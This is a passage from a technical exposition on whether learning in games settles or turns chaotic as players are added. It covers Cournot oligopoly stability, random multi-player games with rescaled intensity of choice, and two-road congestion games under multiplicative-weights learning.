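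A model of the original two firms is therefore correct in the first case but includes the wrong firms in the second. In the third, it wrongly predicts that output will settle, though the actual swings are small and don't grow.

This market is also a pairwise game. A firm with output q earns a profit of q(90 − q) minus the product of q and each rival's output. Each of those products involves only two firms, so the payoffs can be described exactly in pairs. Any two of these firms alone in the market would halve a shared error each round, but four together make it grow, because each firm responds to the sum of its rivals' outputs.

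### Chaos from curved replies

Chaos needs best replies that curve, and then two firms are enough. Rand, in *Exotic phenomena in games and duopoly models* (1978), simply assumed hump-shaped replies. In 1991 Puu derived them from a standard assumption about demand, that consumers spend a fixed amount on the product whatever its price. If that amount is 1, the price is 1/Q, and a firm with unit cost c₁ whose rival makes q₂ has the best reply

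q₁ = √(q₂/c₁) − q₂

With c₁ = 1, firm 1's best reply is 0.16 when its rival produces 0.04, 0.25 when the rival produces 0.25, 0.16 again when the rival produces 0.64, and zero when the rival produces 1. The reply to a small rival is small because a little output already captures most of the spending, and the reply to a very large rival is zero because any output would cost more than it earned.

*Evolutionary Cournot Models with Limited Market Knowledge* (Lamantia, 2014) states that the equilibrium is stable as long as the ratio of the two firms' costs, c₁ and c₂, lies between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2, or about 0.17 and 5.83. This is because, near equilibrium, two rounds of replies multiply a small error by −(c₁ − c₂)²/(4c₁c₂), which is zero for equal costs and reaches −1 at those two ratios. Outside this range, play falls into a cycle whose length doubles repeatedly as the ratio becomes more extreme,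 until play becomes chaotic.

At a cost ratio of 6.25, two rounds of replies stretch the higher-cost firm's whole range of outputs and fold it back over itself. Some outputs then recur after exactly three such double rounds, so the rule is Li–Yorke chaotic by the theorem in the first section. Above 6.25, the formula starts to give negative outputs, so chaos occurs only in a narrow band where one firm's costs are about six times the other's. Puu's duopoly therefore proves that chaos is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is. Other curved models behave similarly. Al-Hdaibat and Alameer (2025) found repeated period doubling in a duopoly with a log-linear price and quadratic costs.

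Adding firms also destabilises Puu's market, but it takes one more firm. With n identical firms, the factor for a shared error is −(n − 2)/2, so the market is borderline with four firms and unstable with five.

With linear demand, chaos can appear if firms also choose how to forecast. Suppose they can either best-reply to the last round for free or pay to predict their rivals correctly. Near equilibrium the free method does almost as well, so most firms use it. With enough firms, this makes output unstable, and the swings grow until paying for a good forecast is worthwhile. Output then calms down, and firms go back to the free method. In simulations with eight firms in each market, the resulting cycle has a positive Lyapunov exponent when firms switch readily to the more profitable method. In this model, adding firms leads to chaos only when firms also switch between forecasting methods.

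### Moving part of the way

Two replies to Theocharis appeared in 1961. Fisher, in *The Stability of the Cournot Oligopoly Solution*, and McManus and Quandt, in *Comments on the stability of the Cournot oligopoly model*, objected that the result depends on how firms adjust. Suppose each firm moves only a fraction θ of the way from its current output to its best reply. A shared deviation then changes each round by the factor

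1 − θ(n + 1)/2

which stays between −1 and 1 if θ is below 4/(n + 1). Four firms are stable if they move less than 80% of the way, nine if they move less than 40%, and 99 if they move less than 4%. With θ = ½, the four firms that started at 17 go to 18.25 and then 17.94.

People in laboratory markets seem to do something like this. In one experiment with four firms, output remained volatile but its average came close to the equilibrium. A mixture of best-replying and copying the previous round's average output best described people's choices. When all firms are off the equilibrium by the same amount, copying the average means keeping output unchanged, so the formula above applies, with θ as the weight on the best reply. But partial adjustment doesn't always work. In another experiment, with five firms and unequal costs, total output kept oscillating.

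*Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012) recounts that the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms if each adjusts continuously, at a speed proportional to its distance from its best reply. This holds for any constants of proportionality. A firm that sees its rivals move can stop before it overshoots. When all n firms have the same constant k, an error in total output fades at a rate of k(n + 1)/2, so it fades faster as firms are added.

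Fisher nevertheless wrote that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers". Villanova and colleagues add "whatever that means", but the limit on θ gives the claim a reasonable meaning, which is that firms adjusting in rounds must take smaller steps to stay stable when there are more of them. Continuous adjustment is the limiting case in which each step is infinitely small.

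### Whether extra firms are extra capacity

The total reaction grows with the number of firms, n, unless each firm's reaction shrinks. The same kind of growth occurs in traffic models, where the parameter that destabilises drivers' route choices is proportional to total traffic (a = Nλ in Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*). On a network, however, a player reacts only to neighbours. In Cournot's market, whether reactions shrink depends on how the model defines an additional firm.

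With constant unit costs, any firm could supply the whole market, so going from four firms to forty adds thirty-six that could each supply it alone. But economists who compare concentrated with competitive markets usually have in mind the same industry divided among more owners. Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, modelled this by splitting a fixed total capacity equally among n firms, with costs that rise steeply as a firm approaches its limit.

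A linear version shows why this helps. Let the cost of making one more unit rise by s with each unit a firm makes. Its best reply becomes (90 − R)/(2 + s), and the total reaction is (n − 1)/(2 + s). If n firms share the industry's plant, each has 1/n of it and runs into rising costs n times as fast, so s = nS, where S describes the industry as a whole. The total reaction is then

(n − 1)/(2 + nS)

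For S = 1, this is below one for any number of firms. For S = 0.5, it reaches one at six firms, so dividing up the capacity isn't enough to preserve stability if costs rise too slowly.

Puu's own model assumes, like the 1991 duopoly, that consumers spend a fixed total amount. Instability would require at least five firms and total fixed costs above four thirds of consumer spending. No firm could make a profit at such an equilibrium, because profits require total fixed costs below two thirds of consumer spending with two firms, and this limit falls towards half as firms are added.

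Börgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, let the number of customers grow along with the number of firms and assumed rising marginal costs. In the linear case this gives the same formula for the total reaction, with S now the rate at which each firm's own marginal cost rises. As n increases, the total reaction approaches 1/S. Apart from its sign, this is also the factor in the textbook cobweb model, where many small producers, such as farmers, plan their output assuming last season's price will continue. Börgers and Janssen proved more generally that a large enough market is stable exactly when the cobweb process is. If demand stays fixed while the number of firms grows, large markets are always unstable.

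They also showed that in these markets the stability of learning goes together with firms' ability to find the equilibrium by reasoning alone. In the example with constant costs, no firm should make more than the monopoly output of 45. If there are two firms, each can infer that the other will make at most 45, so it should make at least 22.5. Each can then infer that the other will make at least 22.5, so it should make at most 33.75, and repeating these steps narrows the range to 30. With three firms, two rivals could together make 90, to which the best reply is zero, so the firms can't rule out any output between 0 and 45. The game still has a single Nash equilibrium, but the firms can't deduce it from one another's rationality.

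All these calculations assume that firms follow the same kind of rule. When firms follow different kinds of rules, adding competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions, according to *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015), which also uses Puu's form of demand.

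## Random games in which every player affects every other

Adding a firm to Cournot's market is destabilising because all of a firm's rivals push it in the same direction. In most games, one opponent's choice may favour an action while another's counts against it. Sanders and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which payoffs follow no pattern. They concluded that complex behaviour, especially chaos, is the norm when such games have many players and actions. Their paper is the main source for the idea that more players mean more chaos. But its implications for adding players depend on whether people become more sensitive to payoffs as the group grows.

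### Drawing a game at random

The method comes from ecology. A model with 100 species needs up to 10,000 numbers to describe how each species affects the others, too many to explore one at a time. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May drew these numbers at random and asked how stability depends on their statistics, such as their variance. He found that an ecosystem becomes unstable when the typical strength of an interaction, multiplied by the square root of the number of species that affect each one, exceeds the rate at which a species would recover on its own. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* traces the study of random games to this idea.

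Around 1990 the physicists Opper and Diederich studied the replicator equation with random payoffs, using mathematics developed for disordered magnets. They found that play converges to a unique rest point under some conditions and never settles under others. Galla and Farmer added memory loss in their two-player games, and Sanders and colleagues extended those games to any number of players.

In a game with n players and k actions each, every player's payoff for every combination of actions comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Payoffs for different combinations are independent. For the same combination, the payoffs of any two players have a correlation of Γ/(n − 1), where Γ is the competition parameter. The players' total payoff then has variance n(1 + Γ), which is zero when Γ = −1, so the game is zero-sum. When Γ is at its maximum, n − 1, all players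 receive identical payoffs.

The division by n − 1 reflects a limit on how strongly the players in a large group can all oppose one another. Two players can have exactly opposite interests, but if A's interests are opposite to those of both B and C, then B and C want the same thing. In a ten-player zero-sum game of this kind, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is −1/9.

The payoffs for each combination of actions stay fixed while the players learn, but when any one opponent switches actions, a player's new payoff is unrelated to the old one. In a Cournot market, by contrast, a firm's profit changes only slightly when a rival makes one more unit.

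Galla and Farmer argue that any particular game is a possible draw, so its Γ and the players' α/β should give a good estimate of whether learning will settle. But Cournot's payoff table is also a possible draw, and it would almost never come up. Random draws show what is typical of payoff tables, which may not be typical of the situations people face. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* partly answers this objection, because it constrains its random payoffs in ways that may represent properties of real games. It also reports that six learning rules commonly fail to converge in complicated, competitive games, so the problem isn't specific to one rule.

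Sanders and colleagues use the learning formula from the first section, except that the payoff uᵢ of an action is now an average over all kⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the opponents' actions, weighted by their probabilities. They study its continuous-time limit, the replicator equation with the friction term for memory loss, in which only the ratio α/β matters. Players who learn continuously cannot overshoot as Cournot's firms did, so any instability must have another cause.

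### Averaging over all games

Nobody can solve the learning equations for one large random game, but it is possible to work out what happens on average over all of them. With very many actions, each action's payoff is the sum of a huge number of small random contributions, so a few averages determine its statistics. A single equation for one representative action can then stand in for the n × k equations of the game. Let x be the action's probability relative to an even mixture, so that x = 1 means a probability of 1/k. The equation is

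(1/x) dx/dt = η(t) + Γ E(t) − (α/β) ln x − ρ(t)

Here η is a random payoff whose statistics depend on how unevenly the opponents play. The α/β term is the friction from memory loss, and ρ keeps the player's probabilities summing to one. E is feedback from the action's own past use. When a player uses an action more, the opponents adjust, which changes what the action earns. If interests conflict (Γ < 0), this feedback lowers the payoff of an action that has become more common. At Γ = 0 the opponents' adjustments are as likely to help as to harm, so the feedback averages to zero.

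Sanders and colleagues assume that play has come to rest, solve for the distribution of x, and then ask whether a small disturbance dies out. At Γ = 0 this takes only a few lines. At rest, ln x equals (β/α)η plus a constant. Let v be the variance of ln x across actions, which measures how unevenly people play. When all the opponents mix evenly, η has a variance of one in the units of the paper. Each opponent who plays unevenly raises the variance by a factor of eᵛ, because the average then covers fewer combinations in effect. With n − 1 opponents, this gives

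v = (β/α)² × exp((n − 1)v)

Now suppose that everyone's probabilities are slightly off. The errors of all n − 1 opponents feed into a player's payoffs and from there into the player's own probabilities. For slow disturbances, this multiplies the mean squared error by (n − 1)v. Play is stable if the factor is less than one, so the boundary is at v = 1/(n − 1). Putting this value into the equation for v gives

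α/β = √(e(n − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718. Learning settles if α/β is above this value, which is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three, 3.30 for five and 4.95 for ten. With α/β = 2, for example, two players settle and three do not.

The condition on v allows less unevenness as the number of players grows. At the boundary, the probability of a typical action differs from its probability in an even mixture by a factor of about 2.7 with two players, but only about 1.4 with ten. Each additional opponent adds a source of error, so the response to each has to be weaker.

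### How much conflict matters

For negative Γ, the equations have to be solved numerically. With two players, the boundary value of α/β falls from 1.65 at Γ = 0 to zero at Γ = −1. With three or more players, it stays above zero, so even zero-sum games have a range of α/β in which learning doesn't settle.

A three-player zero-sum game need not be a contest between any two of its players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The original two can still do whatever they would have done in the two-player game.

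As the number of players grows, the boundary approaches √(e(n − 1)) for every Γ between −1 and 0. The overall degree of conflict hardly affects the boundary in a large group, because the correlation between any two players is close to zero. Sanders and colleagues measure the unstable region by its area in the plane of α/β and Γ. The region is about √(e(n − 1)) wide and Γ covers a range of one, so the area is also about √(e(n − 1)) and grows without limit as n increases.

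The threshold grows without limit, but slowly. Doubling it takes four times as many opponents, and a group with α/β = 10 stays stable up to 37 players. According to the formula and the main text, the boundary moves right, towards larger α/β, as players join. One caption in the paper mistakenly describes it as moving left.

### Simulations with up to five players

Because a simulation has to store all n × kⁿ payoffs, Sanders and colleagues reduced the number of actions as they added players. They gave two players 50 actions each, three players 12, four players 6 and five players 4, so each game had between 5,000 and 5,200 payoffs. They varied α and Γ with β at 0.05, started play from 500 random points for each setting, and recorded how often play converged to a fixed point.

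The computer checked each run every 10,000 rounds. If no probability had varied by more than 1%, the run counted as a fixed point. If play kept returning at regular intervals to within 0.1% of an earlier state, the run counted as a limit cycle. If neither had happened after 500,000 rounds, the run counted as chaos.

The range of α in which play failed to settle grew with the number of players. It matched the calculated boundary well for two players but less well for five, where play settled at somewhat smaller values of α than the theory predicts. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to the small number of actions, since the theory assumes infinitely many. In separate two-player simulations, the unstable region did grow with the number of actions and had almost stopped growing at 50.

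The unstable range grew as the number of players rose from two to five, even though the number of actions fell from 50 to 4 and the number of dimensions from 98 to 15. The fall in actions should by itself have made play more stable, so in one way the result is more convincing.

In games with three players and 20 actions each, behaviour can change abruptly with α. With β = 0.05 and Γ = −0.5, play came to rest quickly at α = 0.1. It followed a long, intricate cycle at α = 0.038 and was chaotic in a few dimensions at α = 0.037. At α = 0.01 it was chaotic in many dimensions, and the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. In general, cycles appeared in a narrow band just below the stability boundary, and chaos appeared at longer memories.

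The evidence that these motions are chaotic is weaker than the evidence that they don't settle. In another three-player example, play looked chaotic for a long time and then collapsed to a fixed point. A run that took more than 500,000 rounds to collapse would count as chaos. Lyapunov exponents would help, though they can also mislead during a long transient. Sanders and colleagues write that they computed exponents extensively and are confident that most of the irregular motion is chaos, and that its dimension usually increases with the number of players. But they mention numerical problems and chose not to publish the values, because their main argument depends only on the failure to converge.

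For two players, Galla and Farmer published estimates based on exponents. They tracked tiny displacements in all 98 directions alongside the actual play, regularly resetting them at right angles to one another so that they would not all line up with the fastest-growing direction. It would be odd if irregular motion that is chaotic with two players were mostly something else with three. Still, readers have to take on trust how much of the irregular motion in larger groups is chaos.

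### When interests align

Chaos was rare when Γ was positive. When players had long memories, play often fell into a limit cycle if their interests were weakly aligned, and almost always came to rest if they were strongly aligned. The point at which it came to rest depended on where it started. To test this, Sanders and colleagues drew 20 games for each setting and started each game from 100 different points. They report that the range of settings with several stable rest points grows with the number of players.

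Adding players to a group with common goals therefore makes the outcome more indeterminate without making the path to it chaotic. A project team may settle on any of several workable divisions of labour and then keep it. This part of the result relies on simulations of small groups, because the method for calculating the boundary fails for positive Γ.

The number of actions matters as well. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game*, co-written by Galla, attributes the complexity of the 2018 games mainly to their large number of possible strategies. We can infer little from those games about large groups in which each member has only a yes-or-no decision.

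### The rescaled intensity of choice

A bigger problem concerns the units of β. The more opponents a player has, the less it matters on average which action the player chooses. Suppose everyone has ten actions and all the opponents mix evenly. With one opponent, the expected payoff of an action is the average of ten random numbers, each with a standard deviation of one, so its standard deviation is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. With four opponents, it is the average of 10,000 numbers, and its standard deviation is only 0.01. In general, with n players who each have k actions, the standard deviation is 1/√(kⁿ⁻¹).

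Players with a fixed β would barely react to payoff differences of 0.01. Sanders and colleagues compensate by multiplying β by √(kⁿ⁻¹), and state their results in terms of β before this multiplication. They acknowledge this openly and argue that learning is only sensible if players favour moves that have worked over moves that haven't. With ten actions, each player in a five-player game is therefore about 32 times as sensitive to a given payoff difference as each player in a two-player game.

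The following worked calculation, which is not in their paper, undoes the rescaling. If β is the players' actual intensity of choice and individual payoffs have a standard deviation of one in every game, the boundary at Γ = 0 becomes

α/β = √(e(n − 1) / kⁿ⁻¹)

The table compares this with the published version.

| Boundary for α/β at Γ = 0 | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
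| **Rescaled β** | 1.65 | 2.33 | 2.86 | 3.30 |
| **Actual β, 10 actions each** | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.090 | 0.033 |
| **Actual β, games as simulated (50, 12, 6 and 4 actions)** | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

When each player has ten actions and β is fixed, the trend reverses. Each extra player narrows the unstable range because payoff differences shrink faster than sources of error accumulate. With ten players, the boundary is 0.00016.

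When measured against actual β (last row), the calculated boundary hardly moves between the two-player and five-player games. In the simulations, the players' actual β rose from 0.35 in the two-player games to 0.60 with three players, 0.73 with four and 0.80 with five. So as the unstable range observed by Sanders and colleagues grew, the players also became more than twice as sensitive. With β held at 0.35, the calculation gives almost no growth.

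Galla and Farmer's estimate from laboratory data, an α/β of about 0.03, shows how much is at stake. If it applied to random games with ten actions and payoffs of this size, five players would be just inside the unstable range, but a sixth would lower the boundary to 0.012 and calm everyone down. With rescaled β, the same 0.03 would be deep in the unstable range for any number of players. (Given the limits of that estimate, neither prediction deserves much trust.)

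### Calm without learning

Stability at a fixed β does not necessarily benefit the players. Their strategies settle because they can hardly tell their actions apart, so they keep choosing almost at random and earn little more than the average payoff.

The near-even mixture may not be the only stable outcome. Take five players with ten actions each and α/β = 0.05, which is above the boundary of 0.033. Suppose the game has a pure equilibrium at which every player's action beats each alternative by at least 0.5. If the players start there, the score of each player's equilibrium action levels off at least 0.5/α above the scores of the alternatives. Multiplying this lead by β gives at least ten, so each alternative has a probability of less than one in 20,000. The same players can therefore mix almost evenly or each stick to one action, depending on where they start.

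Pure equilibria like this are also a problem for the strongest statement in the paper, that competing players' behaviour "will always be complex and will never settle down on an equilibrium" as their number goes to infinity. The calculation shows that rest points at which players spread their choices over very many actions become unstable. It can't rule out that play eventually reaches another kind of rest point, as may have happened in the example that looked chaotic and then collapsed. In a large game, though, this could well take longer than anyone would be willing to wait.

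### Which scaling is realistic

A fixed β is the natural choice if sensitivity to payoffs is a trait of the person or organisation. A negotiator who doesn't think a gain of £100 is worth the effort presumably won't pursue it just because more parties are involved. If the other parties' choices make the average result of every proposal nearly the same, the negotiator will stop caring which one to make.

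The rescaled β suits players who respond to relative differences. A trading firm may act on a tiny average advantage because it can repeat the trade thousands of times. The designers of a learning algorithm may keep reducing exploration until the algorithm reliably picks the better actions, however small their advantage. Someone who looks only at how actions rank, not how much they differ, also behaves more like a player with rescaled β.

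Rescaling would also be right if the stakes rose fast enough with the size of the group. If each player has ten actions, individual payoffs would need to grow tenfold for every two extra players, which makes them 10,000 times larger in a group of ten than in a group of two. Such growth is conceivable for one or two extra players, but it is hard to think of an example for a large group.

Even players who care about tiny differences have to detect them. Players in the model see each action's exact average payoff, but real players would see only individual outcomes, which in these games vary by about one from round to round. Measuring an average to within 0.01 would take about 10,000 rounds, during which the opponents would have to keep their strategies fixed. In general, with n players and k actions each, the number of rounds needed is about kⁿ⁻¹, the number of combinations of the opponents'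 actions. For ten players with ten actions each, this is a billion. Real players would change their strategies long before then, in response to luck. Their behaviour might be just as hard to forecast, but the cause would be noise rather than chaos.

So the fixed β seems the better default for groups of more than a few people, while the rescaled β is defensible for small groups and for well-tuned algorithms. The conclusion that chaos becomes dominant as n goes to infinity depends on using the rescaled β at large n, where it is hardest to justify.

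The published trend also has some independent support. Hussain and Belardinelli (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, recount an earlier theorem on Q-learners in arbitrary games. It gives an amount of exploration that guarantees convergence to a unique equilibrium, and this amount rises with the number of players. However, the guarantee has to cover the worst case, including games in which the influence of extra opponents doesn't average out, so it doesn't show that learners typically need more exploration when there are more players.

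Payoff differences fade this quickly in random games because every opponent's choice reshuffles the payoffs independently. In Cournot's market, only total output matters, so the rivals' influence adds up. It also adds up, though more slowly, when a player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games.

### A Reynolds number for games

Sanders and colleagues wanted a number for games that would work like the Reynolds number for fluids. The Reynolds number compares the forces that keep a fluid moving with the viscosity that damps it. Engineers can calculate it from a few quantities and use it to estimate, without a detailed simulation, whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent. For games, Sanders and colleagues propose β/α, since Galla and Farmer had already compared β to a driving force and α to damping. Complex behaviour becomes more likely as β/α increases, though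 the threshold also depends on Γ and n.

But a Reynolds number has no units, and β/α does. If an experimenter records payoffs in pence instead of pounds, the same behaviour corresponds to a β one hundredth as large. Galla and Farmer note that β matters only in combination with the size of the payoffs. A version without units would therefore include s, the standard deviation of the actions' average payoffs when all opponents mix evenly. At Γ = 0, the condition for instability is then

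(β/α) × s × √(e(n − 1)) > 1

Both scalings satisfy this condition. Rescaling β keeps βs constant as players join, so the number grows with √(n − 1). With a fixed β, s shrinks and the number usually falls. To apply the theory to a particular situation, one therefore needs to know how much the average payoff varies between actions, as well as how many players there are.

*Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* continues the search for such a number and reports that memory loss and the degree of competition now seem mainly to determine stability in several kinds of complex game. This is encouraging, but all of these games have random payoffs. The real test would be to predict from a few measurements whether people's play will settle down in a laboratory game whose payoffs were not drawn at random.

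### Letting only two players adapt

So far, the comparison has been between different games, one with few players and another with many. Modelling a five-party negotiation as a two-party one is different, because it keeps the same game and payoffs but lets only two parties adapt and holds the others' behaviour constant.

The formula also covers this case. Suppose a game has five players with ten actions each, Γ = 0 and a fixed β. If three of the players always play each of their actions with equal probability, the other two face an ordinary two-player game in which each payoff is an average over the 1,000 combinations of the three players' actions. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.032, so the boundary for the pair is at α/β = 0.016, compared with 0.033 when all five players adapt.

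If the true α/β is 0.025, the two-player model settles but the real negotiation doesn't. The ratio between the two boundaries is √(n − 1), which is two for five players and three for ten. This ratio doesn't depend on how β is scaled, because both calculations use the same players and payoffs. The stability factor (n − 1)v depends on the number of opponents who adapt, and the two-player model includes only one of them.

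The modeller would make the opposite error by ignoring the other three parties and giving the pair a new random game with payoffs of the original size. The boundary for that game is 0.52, so at α/β = 0.1 the model would predict that the two parties' strategies fluctuate endlessly, although in the real group of five both parties could settle into mixing almost evenly.

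## Drivers choosing between two roads as traffic grows

Adding players to a random game dilutes the effect of any one choice on average payoffs, but every car added to a road slows down everyone already on it. Economists and computer scientists study this effect in congestion games, where the payoff of a choice depends only on how many players make it. Many learning rules provably converge in these games. However, *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that drivers who learn by multiplicative weights stop converging once there is enough traffic, even with only two roads.

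### From delays to a one-line map

Suppose N hundred cars drive from a suburb to a city every morning, and a share x of them takes the first road. Each hundred cars adds 0.7 minutes to the journey on the first road and 0.3 minutes on the second, which is wider. The delays are 0.7Nx and 0.3N(1 − x) minutes. At x = 0.3 both are 0.21N minutes and nobody can save time by switching, so this is the Nash equilibrium. One car has no noticeable effect on the delays, so this is a population game, and the number x fully describes its state.

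More generally, if the two coefficients add up to 1, the equilibrium share b on the first road equals the coefficient of the second road. The delay on each road is then b(1 − b)N.

Every evening, all drivers hear the day's delays on both roads. With a learning rate of ε, multiplicative weights multiplies a road's weight by 1 − ε for each minute of delay, so β = ln(1/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.1, β ≈ 0.105. If d₁ and d₂ are the two delays, the next day's share is

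x exp(−βd₁) / [x exp(−βd₁) + (1 − x) exp(−βd₂)]

Here d₁ − d₂ = N(x − b), so dividing top and bottom by x's exponential gives

x → x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))), where a = βN

To see when the equilibrium is stable, look at the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). They fall by exactly a(x − b) each day. Near the equilibrium, a small change in x changes the log-odds by 1/(b(1 − b)) times as much, so each day multiplies a small error by

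1 − ab(1 − b)

The error dies out if this factor is above −1, which means a < 2/(b(1 − b)). For b = 0.3, the limit is 9.52. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reaches this limit at N ≈ 90, or about 9,000 cars.

The condition is more practical when written in terms of D, the delay that everyone suffers at equilibrium. Since ab(1 − b) = βD, the equilibrium is stable when βD < 2. In the example, D is 19 minutes at the threshold. The product βD has no units, so it is the kind of number that Sanders and colleagues were looking for.

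### Cycles, chaos and cycles again

With 6,000 cars, if 40% of drivers take the first road one day, 26%, 31% and 30% take it on the next three days. In this model, a stable equilibrium attracts every starting point at which both roads carry some traffic. For b = 0.3, the map has the following long-run behaviour with larger numbers of cars.

| Cars | a | Share on the first road | Average delay per driver, compared with equilibrium |
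|---|---|---|---|
| **6,000** | 6.3 | 30% every day | the same |
| **12,000** | 12.6 | 55%, 5%, then repeats | 30% longer |
| **17,500** | 18.4 | 6%, 84%, 0.02%, then repeats | 70% longer |
| **142,500** | 150 | nearly everyone on three days in ten, nearly nobody on the other seven | almost twice as long |

The two-day cycle arises because drivers overreact to yesterday's jam. As traffic grows, the cycle lengthens to four days, and further doublings of its length lead to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for every b other than 0.5, enough traffic makes the map Li–Yorke chaotic, with cycles of every possible length and positive topological entropy. If the roads are identical (b = 0.5), chaos never appears, and above a = 8 all but a countable set of starting points lead to a two-day cycle.

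The proof finds a three-day cycle, like the one in the row for 17,500 cars. The map is Li–Yorke chaotic at that number of cars, but the cycle passes almost exactly through a point where the map is flat. Small deviations from the cycle therefore nearly vanish each time around, and nearly every starting point ends up in the cycle. Commuters would see the same traffic pattern repeat every three days.

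Very heavy traffic can also restore regularity. In *Interval Maps Mimicking Circle Rotations*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2024) proved that if b is a fraction m/r in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every starting point settles into a cycle of r days. In such traffic, almost everyone takes the same road each day. The first road's log-odds rise by about ab on each day it is empty and fall by about a(1 − b) on each day it is full. With b = 3/10, three falls cancel seven rises, so the pattern repeats after ten days. The proof's conditions already hold at a = 150, the last row of the table. The theorem doesn't cover irrational values of b, and its conditions require more traffic when r is larger.

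The claim that chaos is inevitable as traffic grows is therefore true in the Li–Yorke sense but misleading as a forecast. At some traffic levels, though, typical paths are chaotic, and some of the best evidence for this comes from work on long-run frequencies.

### Equilibrium on average, but worse journeys

The long-run average share of drivers on the first road is exactly b, whether play settles, cycles or is chaotic. The log-odds fall by a(x − b) each day, so after T days they have fallen by a times the sum of the daily deviations from b. But the log-odds stay within fixed bounds, because each road becomes very attractive when it is nearly empty. The sum of the deviations is therefore bounded too, so their average over T days goes to zero as T grows.

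Journey times don't average out in the same way. On a day when a share x takes the first road, the average delay per driver is

N [b(1 − b) + (x − b)²]

The second term is never negative, so deviations from x = b in either direction make the average journey longer. The equilibrium, x = b, is therefore also the best possible outcome, and what computer scientists call the price of anarchy, the ratio of the cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible cost, is 1. In the long run, the average delay is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the equilibrium delay, where V is the variance of x.

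With two identical roads and 9,500 cars, each road's share of the cars alternates between 14.5% and 85.5%, and drivers' average delay is 50% longer than at equilibrium. With 19,000 cars, the share alternates between less than 1% and more than 99%. Each road's delay, averaged over all days, still matches the equilibrium, but nearly all the drivers are on the road that is full that day, so they rarely benefit from the empty one.

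A driver who takes the first road every day does better than the learners, with an average delay equal to the equilibrium delay, b(1 − b)N. The learners' regret is therefore NV minutes per trip. Unlike in zero-sum games, regret is large here even though the average flow exactly matches the equilibrium.

Chotibut and colleagues write that the average cost can be arbitrarily high. This is true of the delay in minutes, which grows with traffic. But with two such roads, the average delay is never more than twice the delay at equilibrium, because if the share of drivers on one road averages b, its variance is at most b(1 − b). With more roads, the ratio could be higher. If everyone picks the same one of ten identical roads, the delay is ten times what it would be with an even split.

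### Forecasting frequencies

Chaos makes it impossible to forecast which road will be jammed on a particular day next year, but it may still be possible to forecast how often jams will occur. Such a forecast can use an invariant measure, which is a distribution of x that the map leaves unchanged, so that if today's share is drawn at random from it, tomorrow's share has the same distribution. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) studies the invariant measures that describe long-run behaviour from a substantial range of starting points. Where such a measure exists, it determines the long-run averages of the delay, the regret and any other continuous function of x from those starting points.

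Numerical evidence suggests that the long-run distribution of play has a density, with no stable cycle, at a ≈ 31.05 and b ≈ 0.375. These values correspond to about 29,500 cars with a learning rate of 0.1. Typical paths are chaotic, but they all spend the same share of time in any given part of the range, so a planner could work out the average delay without knowing where play began.

A statistical forecast isn't always possible. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, a stable four-day cycle exists alongside a stable six-day cycle. For some values of b and some values of a between 27 and 27.01, there are two separate chaotic regions. The average flow is b in all these cases, but average delays can depend on which cycle or region play has entered. Tiny changes in a or b can also change the type of behaviour, so a statistical forecast needs accurate estimates of a and b, and real traffic varies from day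 to day by far more than these tiny changes.

### Drivers who differ, adapt or forget

The results so far assume that all drivers react equally strongly and start with the same probabilities. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* drops both assumptions, and includes an example with 999 types of driver. If a is below 8 for every type, play converges. This bound works for any pair of roads because 2/(b(1 − b)) is never less than 8. Once play has converged, the total flow on the first road is b wherever play started, but there are infinitely many ways to divide that flow among the types, and the starting point determines which one occurs.

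If all types react strongly enough and b isn't 0.5, the map becomes Li–Yorke chaotic again. Variety among drivers does little to prevent this because they all respond to the same difference in delays. Each day, the log-odds of every type shift in the same direction, by an amount proportional to that type's a, so once the starting point is fixed, a single number can track all 999 types. Unlike in the random games, a larger population doesn't add dimensions to the motion.

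Drivers could also change their learning rate over time. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras (2023) let drivers take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better and larger steps when the two look alike. They proved that Li–Yorke chaos persists if the rates stay above a sufficiently high minimum. The usual argument from three-day cycles fails when the learning rule changes, so they instead matched different starting points to different infinite sequences of zeros and ones.

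This scheme was unlikely to calm traffic. Drivers judge the roads by the average of a(x − b), which goes to zero for the same reason that the average flow goes to b. The roads therefore end up looking alike to the drivers, who then take the largest steps the scheme allows. The result is not evidence against a scheme that takes smaller steps when traffic swings widely.

Forgetting has two opposite effects, one of which is to make traffic less stable. With memory loss α, the log-odds keep only a fraction 1 − α of their old value each day before the new delays are added. For identical roads, this lowers the stability threshold from a = 8 to a = 4(2 − α), which is 4 for drivers who remember only yesterday. Old scores dampen drivers' reactions to new delays, much as partial adjustment dampens the reactions of Cournot's firms, and forgetting weakens this damping.

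However, what follows the loss of stability is simpler. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, Bielawski and colleagues proved that for large a, almost all paths end in a two-day cycle if

(1 − α)/(2 − α) < b < 1/(2 − α)

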